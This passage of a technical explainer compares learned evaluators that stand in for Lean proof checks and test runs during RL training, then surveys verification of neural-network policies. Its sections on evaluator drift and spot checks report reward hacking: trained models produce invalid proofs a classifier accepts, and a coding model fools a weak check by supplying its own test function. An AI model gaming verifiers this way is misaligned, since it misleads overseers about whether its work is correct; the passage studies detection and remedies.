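Cascade predictions without Lean gave 59.0%, close to the 59.8% from Lean with a 13-second limit. Combining them did better than either alone, probably because they fail on different proofs. Lean misses proofs that take too long to check, and the cascade's mistakes may have little to do with checking time. Using the verdicts Lean finishes in time also adds no waiting, because Lean runs on CPUs while the cascade runs on GPUs.

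Training with ModernBERT, by far the fastest evaluator, left the model worse than before. The one-token classifier improved the model, but by less than half as much as the cascade, even with its better threshold of 0.86. Accuracy therefore mattered much more than speed here. Even an instantaneous cascade would cut only another 90 seconds from a 720-second step.

These results all come from one model and one benchmark. The model could also often solve the training problems, which keeps the proportion of valid proofs high. At a 9% success rate, as in the earlier ProofNet example, most of the proofs the cascade accepted would be invalid.

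### The evaluators got worse during training

The evaluators stayed fixed while the model changed. To see how this affected their accuracy, Milikic and colleagues continued the hybrid runs to step 250 and later compared each evaluator's predictions with Lean's verdicts on all rollouts from three steps. The first three columns give the false-positive rate. The last column multiplies the rate at step 250 by the share of rollouts without a Lean verdict. This assumes that the evaluator is no worse on those rollouts than on the others.

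| Evaluator | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Invalid proofs rewarded at step 250 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 16% |
| One-token classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 44% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 66% |

The ModernBERT evaluator accepted nearly everything, so the reward had almost stopped depending on correctness. Its accuracy is therefore a rough estimate of the share of the model's rollouts that were valid proofs. By this estimate, the share fell from a little over half at step 25 to about 29% at step 125.

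The cascade's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 81.9% by step 125, then barely changed. Its false-positive rate kept rising, though more slowly. The published test scores are from about step 170, so they don't show whether the extra false positives had started to harm the model by step 250, or what would happen over thousands of steps.

The false-positive rate can rise without the model discovering a clever trick. Each update makes rejected proofs less likely and accepted proofs more likely. Invalid proofs that the evaluator rejects therefore disappear faster than those it accepts, so it accepts a larger share of the invalid proofs that remain. This becomes damaging when the accepted invalid proofs start to displace valid ones, as they did with ModernBERT.

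Training curves may not reveal that a verifier is accepting incorrect outputs. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a fixed check that accepts every correct output and some incorrect ones. They prove that no monitor can detect the incorrect ones if its only information about correctness is the check's verdicts, because those verdicts would be the same if every accepted output were correct.

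A hybrid run provides more information because Lean checks 43% of the rollouts. The trainer could compare Lean's results with the cascade's predictions at every step, with almost no extra computation, and stop training if the false-positive rate rose too far. The comparison would be somewhat biased because it would cover only proofs that Lean reached and finished checking within 90 seconds.

### Retraining and spot checks

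An obvious remedy is to retrain the evaluator on recent rollouts. Milikic and colleagues suggest using the Lean verdicts from hybrid training for this, but they haven't tested it.

There is some evidence from other tasks that retraining the reward model between rounds helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained a small model to write summaries, using a reward model that predicts which summary people would prefer. Retraining the reward model between rounds raised the share of comparisons won from 59.7% to 68.6% with two rounds and 74.9% with five, although each figure comes from a single run. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also updates the reward model during training, alternating two updates of the language model with one of the reward model.

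Retraining the reward model very frequently gave worse results in the summarization experiments. The suggested reason is that a second network, which estimates how well the model being trained will do, needs time to adjust to each new reward model. GRPO has no such network, so frequent retraining might work better with it. For Lean, the retraining data should also include some of the proofs whose checks were cancelled, because those are the proofs for which the predictions are used.

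The other main remedy is spot checks, in which Lean would check a sample of the proofs that the cascade accepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the choice of sample matters a great deal. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a weak check that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. At the start, 24% of its programs did so. They applied a stronger check to about a third of the accepted programs, which they chose in different ways.

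When they picked individual programs at random for the strong check, the model was still cheating in 46–56% of its programs near the end of training. When they checked the groups with the fewest accepted programs first, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many strong checks. GRPO gives an accepted rollout a larger advantage when few others in its group are accepted, so catching a false positive in such a group prevents a larger update in the wrong direction.

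The penalty matters as well. Suppose the cascade accepts two proofs out of eight and both are wrong:

| Reward for the two wrong proofs | Their advantage | Advantage of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 (treated as ordinary failures) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (penalized) | −1.73 | 0.58 |

Treating the two as ordinary failures only cancels the harmful update, while the penalty reverses it. Li and colleagues found that, with the milder correction, choosing groups with few accepted programs was no better than choosing groups at random.

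This method is untested with a learned evaluator for Lean. It seems well suited, because groups with few accepted proofs usually belong to hard theorems, where an accepted proof is most likely to be wrong. In a batch of 1,024, the cascade decides about 580 rewards and accepts perhaps 340 of those proofs. Checking a third of those accepted proofs on 64 workers, with a 60-second limit per proof, would take at most two minutes, or up to 36% of the time that the hybrid reward saves.

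A more cautious design uses the learned score only when the exact check provides no signal. *VeriGate* (2026) does this for groups whose rollouts all get the same verdict, using a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When that model supplied the whole reward, its score rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. The gated version avoided this, but verified correctness stayed close to zero with every method on the hard problems in the comparison. The design also saves no verification time, because the exact check still has to run on every rollout.

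### When does the evaluator repay its cost?

Training the one-token classifier took about 192 GPU-hours and training the feedback model took 536, or 728 for the cascade. One epoch of GRPO used about 400 GPU-hours with Lean alone and 270 with the hybrid reward. The cascade therefore repays its training cost after

728 / (400 − 270) = 5.6 runs,

or six complete runs. The saving is 330 seconds on eight GPUs per step, so six short runs are equivalent to about 1,000 steps of a longer one. A single long run could repay the cost, but the cascade would then face more drift than anyone has measured.

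This calculation leaves out the time Lean takes to produce the labels. At the faster of the two speeds that the EPFL team measured for its Lean setup, about 5.6 proofs per second across 64 workers, checking 4.84 million programs takes ten days. At the slower speed, 0.835 proofs per second, it takes 67 days. Lean worked for about 20 hours in the Lean-only training run, so labelling takes as much Lean time as 12 to 80 such runs, although no GPUs have to wait for the labels. The 728 hours also leave out the GPU time spent generating the additional proof attempts.

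Other teams can avoid most of these costs because the EPFL team has published its models and data. The evaluators learned the behaviour of one Lean version, from January 2025, but this may not be a serious limitation, since that version and an older one gave the same verdict on 98.9% of the 23,092 proofs the researchers checked. A larger risk is that another team's model makes mistakes that were not in the evaluators' training data.

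The engineering improvements described earlier are an alternative to a learned evaluator. With more processor cores or overlapped checks, the EPFL step could take 630–690 seconds using Lean alone, compared with 720 seconds for the hybrid reward, and the verdicts would remain exact. Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that teams with many more CPUs may gain less from learned evaluation. The cascade is most useful when GPUs are available and CPU cores are scarce.

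### Replacing test runs

Learned evaluators can also predict the results of ordinary tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to compare two programs for the same problem. For training data, they ran GRPO for 250 steps with test results as the reward and built 52,574 pairs from the rollouts, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed. They added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check relevance as well as quality.

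During training, a program that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0. Any other program with score s gets ln(1 + eˢ), which is always positive. The syntax check prevents code with invalid syntax from earning a high reward because it looks plausible.

The next table gives the average score on four programming benchmarks after training on the same 24,000 problems:

| Reward | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
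|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Test results | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |

CodeScaler surprisingly beat the tests it learned from. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its graded scores, which can distinguish between programs that all fail or all pass. Graded scores aren't enough on their own, because Skywork and AceCodeRM also give them and both did worse than tests. CodeScaler also started from the general Skywork model, so it had information that the tests didn't provide. Learning from a similar model's rollouts on the same problems probably helped a great deal, but it meant the researchers had to complete a test-based training run first.

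CodeScaler can score programs for problems without tests, but adding 20,000 such problems to the training raised the smaller model's average only from 38.6 to 39.6. The reported gain of 14.6 points is measured against the untrained model, and training on the original problems alone provided 13.6 of those points.

CodeScaler's reported tenfold speed advantage comes from choosing the best of eight finished programs, a task in which the competing method had to write its own tests. For 467 problems, writing the tests took 979 seconds and running them took 517, while CodeScaler took 146. Where tests already exist, as in most training, CodeScaler is therefore about 3.5 times as fast. CodeScaler also uses a GPU to replace work that CPUs can do.

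CodeScaler ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in 87.9% of pairs. This figure is almost the same as the cascade's accuracy, but the task is easier because the evaluator only has to compare two programs, not decide whether one is correct. The one-token classifier for Lean scored 90.5% on the same measure, and the model in training still learned to produce invalid proofs that the classifier accepted.

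No such decline appeared with CodeScaler. In a run extended to 650 steps, its scores and the share of correct programs rose together. However, it tends to give longer programs higher scores, which a model could exploit. In one problem, the task was to find the number of swaps needed to move all black balls to the right. A correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.9, while an incorrect one of 661 characters, which moved them to the left, scored 7.5.

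In *RM-RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate whether a newly written unit test is useful, based on whether it runs correctly, covers more of the code, and catches more artificial bugs. Checking for caught bugs normally means running the tests again on many altered copies of the program. They trained the model on 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go. One version processed all samples in under three hours, compared with several days for building and running everything.

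RM-RF's average F1 score, which combines false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69. On newer projects it was often around 0.6. Some totals look much more accurate because errors cancel out. For tests written by one language model, RM-RF classified 29% as useful when the true share was 30%. But it predicted 40% for Go, where the true share was 56%, and 18% for Java, where it was 2%. A reward has to be right about individual outputs, so the overall total is a poor guide to how well RM-RF would work in training.

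| | EPFL cascade | CodeScaler | RM-RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces | Lean checks of proofs | Test runs of programs | Builds and runs that measure the value of new tests |
| Training data | 4.84 million programs | 52,574 pairs, plus mismatched ones | 22,285 examples |
| Accuracy | 87.8% of verdicts | 87.9% of pairs | F1 of 0.69 |
| Speed advantage | 4.2 times, one GPU against 64 Lean workers | 3.5 times if tests exist, 10 times if not | Hours instead of days |
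| Tested as a reward | Yes, with and without Lean | Yes, without tests | No |

Bruches and colleagues name the missing training experiment as a limitation. This matters because a model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for repairs to real software, warns that a model that can pick the best of several attempts may not work well in reinforcement learning. Its own reward model did work there. A model trained with it solved three percentage points more tasks on a standard benchmark than one trained with test results alone.

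## Does the same cost arise when the thing checked is a neural-network policy?

In robotics and games, reinforcement learning trains a policy, often a neural network that reads an observation, such as a screen image, and chooses an action. Verifying the policy means checking whether it chooses the same action, or stays safe, for every observation in some range. An exact check can take as long as it does for a program, and it must be repeated after every update to the network, whereas a verified program or proof stays correct even if the model that wrote it changes. Training therefore usually relies on approximate bounds, or on a check of the environment that finishes before training starts.

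### Robustness and activation patterns

Sensor readings are never perfectly accurate, and an attacker may alter them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label (for a policy, the same action) to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each component.

Most of these networks consist of neurons that compute a weighted sum z and then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver can quickly check whether any allowed input changes the action. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, just as n branches in a program can produce 2ⁿ paths.

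Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It still took an average of 2.7 hours to prove one safety property for each of 41 networks, and it timed out on four others.

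Robustness checks on a single network took from one second to four hours:

| Allowed change δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Robust, 57 s | Robust, 1 s | Robust, 6 s |
| 0.025 | Robust, 609 s | Robust, 53 s | Robust, 221 s |
| 0.05 | Not robust, 24 s | Robust, 99 s | Robust, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | Not robust, 239 s | Robust, 436 s | Robust, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | Not robust, 135 s | Robust, 863 s | Robust, 14,560 s |

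A larger δ makes a proof slower because more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

Katz and colleagues also argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. ReLUs can express logical conditions. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many such conditions, and its output reaches the maximum only when they all hold at once. Deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide.

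### Certificates expire

A proof of robustness applies to one set of weights. After an update, the policy may still be robust, but the old proof no longer shows this, so the verifier has to run again.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an Atari training run that included 4.5 million steps of robust training, with an update on 128 game states after every eight steps. Checking every state in those updates exactly would require 72 million proofs. At one second per proof, the fastest time in the table above, a single processor would need 2.3 years. The proofs would probably take much longer, because the layer sizes imply about 22,000 ReLUs per network, compared with 300 for ACAS Xu.

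### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the exact search with simple arithmetic. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, the centre of the range passes through a layer like an ordinary input, while the layer multiplies half the range's width by the absolute values of its weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of the resulting range.

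Suppose a car's controller measures x, the amount by which the car exceeds its target speed, and uses one neuron to score each of two actions:

- score for braking = ReLU(2x)
- score for coasting = ReLU(x)

At x = 1, the scores are 2 and 1, so the controller brakes. IBP gives these ranges if the measurement may be slightly wrong:

| Possible error | x | Braking | Coasting | Does IBP prove that the car brakes? |
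|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | No, the ranges overlap |

The controller brakes for every positive x, because the braking score, 2x, is then greater than the coasting score, x. It is therefore robust to any error below 1, but IBP can prove this only for errors below 1/3. With an error of 0.5, IBP compares the braking score at x = 0.5 with the coasting score at x = 1.5, although x can't have both values at once.

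IBP is therefore loose but sound, meaning the true scores always lie within the calculated ranges. It produces false negatives but no false positives, apart from possible rounding errors. In contrast, the Lean cascade's errors in the previous section were mostly false positives. IBP needs only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary evaluation and runs no search that could time out.

Training can tighten the bounds by changing the network. If the coasting neuron's weight fell from 1 to 0, its score would always be 0, and IBP would certify every error below 1. But the score would no longer reflect how good coasting is, so the training objective has to balance provable robustness with accurate scores.

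### Adding the bounds to the training loss

Oikarinen and colleagues do this in a method called RADIAL-RL. One version extends deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network predicts the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction, or Q-value. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has two parts:

loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × overlap penalty

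In the Atari runs with DQN, κ was 0.8. If a is the action taken and y is an alternative with a Q-value lower by D, the penalty for y is

D × max(0, highest possible score of y − lowest possible score of a + D/2)

In the car example, D is 1. With an error of 0.5, the penalty is 1 × (1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5) = 1. It falls to 0.1 with an error of 0.2, and to 0 with an error of 0.1. Because the penalty is multiplied by D, overlap hardly matters when two actions are almost equally good.

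The reward is still the game score. The bounds are used in the loss, whose gradient shows how each weight affects the overlap. A yes-or-no verdict from Reluplex wouldn't provide this information, even if Reluplex ran instantly.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the policies on four Atari games. For every frame, the attack searched for a harmful perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. SA-DQN is an earlier method from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020).

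| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attack | SA-DQN, attack | RADIAL-DQN, no attack | RADIAL-DQN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 1,237.0 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 44,300 | 44,495 | 44,445 |

Ordinary DQN lost nearly all of its score to input changes too small to see, while RADIAL-DQN kept its full score. But this result depends on how large a gap the penalty requires. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the gap from D/2 to 3D/4, the RoadRunner score without an attack fell from 44,495 to 4,870.

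They also trained policies on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On new levels of the game CoinRun, ordinary training and RADIAL gave the same score without an attack, about 6.7. When an attack changed pixels by up to 5/255, the ordinary policy fell to 3.4 and the RADIAL policy stayed at 6.7. In simulated robotics, RADIAL sometimes lowered the score without an attack. Its policy for Half Cheetah, a running robot, scored 4,724, compared with 5,566 for ordinary training.

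Robust training took about eight hours per ProcGen policy, twice as long as ordinary training. On Atari, RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours in total and SA-DQN took 35. This overhead is much more predictable than a solver's, because the time needed to compute the bounds depends on the size of the network and not on how hard a particular state is to verify.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

A policy that survives one attack may still fail under a stronger one. SA-DQN scored 44,300 on RoadRunner under attack, but the bounds proved that its action would stay the same in only 60% of states, compared with 99.4% for RADIAL-DQN.

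Even when a high proportion of decisions is certified, a long episode can include several that are not. If 99.4% of 1,000 decisions are certified, about six are uncertified, and if each of these allows two actions, there are 64 possible episodes to examine. If only 60% are certified, about 400 are uncertified and there are more than 10¹¹⁹ possible episodes, so exponential growth is again a problem.

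Oikarinen and colleagues use a score called Greedy Worst-Case Reward to avoid examining them all. At each step, it follows the worst-rated action that the bounds can't rule out. The score is a useful estimate but not a guarantee. In a small test on Freeway, it matched an exhaustive search in 37 of 40 episodes at two of the attack strengths and was too high in the other three episodes.

Proving that the policy's actions stay the same also doesn't show that those actions are safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every time step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. The proof also covers only the allowed changes to the input. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) finds that ordinarily trained policies can withstand changes in brightness, contrast or rotation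 better than SA-DQN and RADIAL policies. Such changes often move pixels by far more than 1/255, so the bounds don't cover them.

Later work uses the certified radius in training. This radius is the largest error for which a method can prove that the action stays the same. In the car example, IBP's certified radius is 1/3. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adds a loss that enlarges a certified radius, and uses a second network to keep training stable. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reports that training policies to avoid risk generally improved the guaranteed reward, but that too much risk aversion lowered it.

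### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that methods more precise than IBP were worse for training image classifiers, even though a more precise method certifies more inputs of a given network. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with five methods, then measured how many test images each method could certify against pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher tightness score means that a method can certify more on an ordinary network.

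| Method | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox's bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's on any network, so training with hBox couldn't give a worse result if the optimizer were perfect. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent finds the weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes.

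CROWN's lower bound can jump suddenly during training because CROWN uses one of two formulas for the lower bound of a ReLU, depending on the ReLU's input range. For example, a network might output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound is 1, which is exact. As soon as w rises above 0, CROWN switches formulas and the bound drops to almost 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient just before the jump does not indicate that the bound is about to drop. IBP's bound stays at 1 on both sides of the jump.

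When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. The bounds of DeepZ and CROWN follow ratios of polynomials, whose maximum degree grows rapidly as the network grows. For three layers of 100 neurons with ReLUs between them, the paper's formula allows a degree up to 60,000. Such a curve can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

There is some evidence of the same effect in reinforcement learning. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained RADIAL-DQN with CROWN-IBP bounds, which are tighter but slower to compute, and the tighter bounds gave no consistent benefit. Under the 1/255 attack, the RoadRunner score fell from 44,445 to 34,160, the Freeway score rose slightly from 33.4 to 34.0, and the scores in the other two games changed little.

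Better training methods may remove the paradox. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths out the jumps and local optima in the loss so that tighter bounds become usable. It also notes that leading methods deliberately shrink IBP's bounds during training until they are no longer sound. With those methods, a final certificate has to come from a separate, sound check.

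### Verifying the environment before training

Shielding avoids repeated proofs because it doesn't analyze the network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a table of safe actions, called a shield, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. During training, the shield either limits the policy to safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The shield doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after every update.

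One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield comes from a backward search:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
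3. Repeat the second step until no new states qualify.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

At 94 litres, opening the valve could add 6 litres in three seconds and fill the tank, so the shield blocks it. At 93 litres, the level can't exceed 99, so opening is safe.

The search for the tank covers 602 states and takes less than a second. For two small grid worlds and a simulated car, computing the shield took between 0.6 and 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

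These guarantees require a model that includes everything the real environment might do. If the outflow could reach 2 litres per second, the tank could run dry despite the shield. The shield usually has to stay in place after training, because the policy may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects. For simple grid environments, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically, then computes the shield once before training.

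The main limit is the number of states. Four robots that can each be anywhere on a 15 × 9 grid have 135⁴, or about 332 million, possible combinations of positions. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) reports that PRISM, a widely used model checker, typically took 46 to 118 seconds and at least 5 gigabytes of memory on models with over a million states. If memory grew in proportion to the number of states, the four robots would need more than a terabyte.

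Continuous measurements make this worse because the model has to divide them into cells. Four variables with 100 intervals each give 100 million cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) shrinks the finished shield by using a decision tree to merge neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, but the tool must still compute the cells first. Alshiekh and colleagues kept the car's model small by limiting the shield's input to which side of the car was close to a wall.

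### Checking at every decision

When the environment is unknown, a shield can't be complete before training starts. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn a model from experience and train a backup policy only for safety. Before each action, their system estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the backup policy takes over after that action. If the risk is too high, the backup policy acts instead. The model and the backup policy both change during training, so the system has to repeat this check.

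Model checking slows training substantially even in a small game. On a miniature version of Pac-Man, training ran at about 2,600 frames per second without model checking, 250 with exact model checking and 27 with statistical model checking, which estimates the risk from simulated runs. At those speeds, one million frames would take about 6 minutes, 67 minutes and 10 hours. Both methods analyze a model of the game and not the weights of a neural network, so these speeds don't measure how long exact verification of the policy would take.
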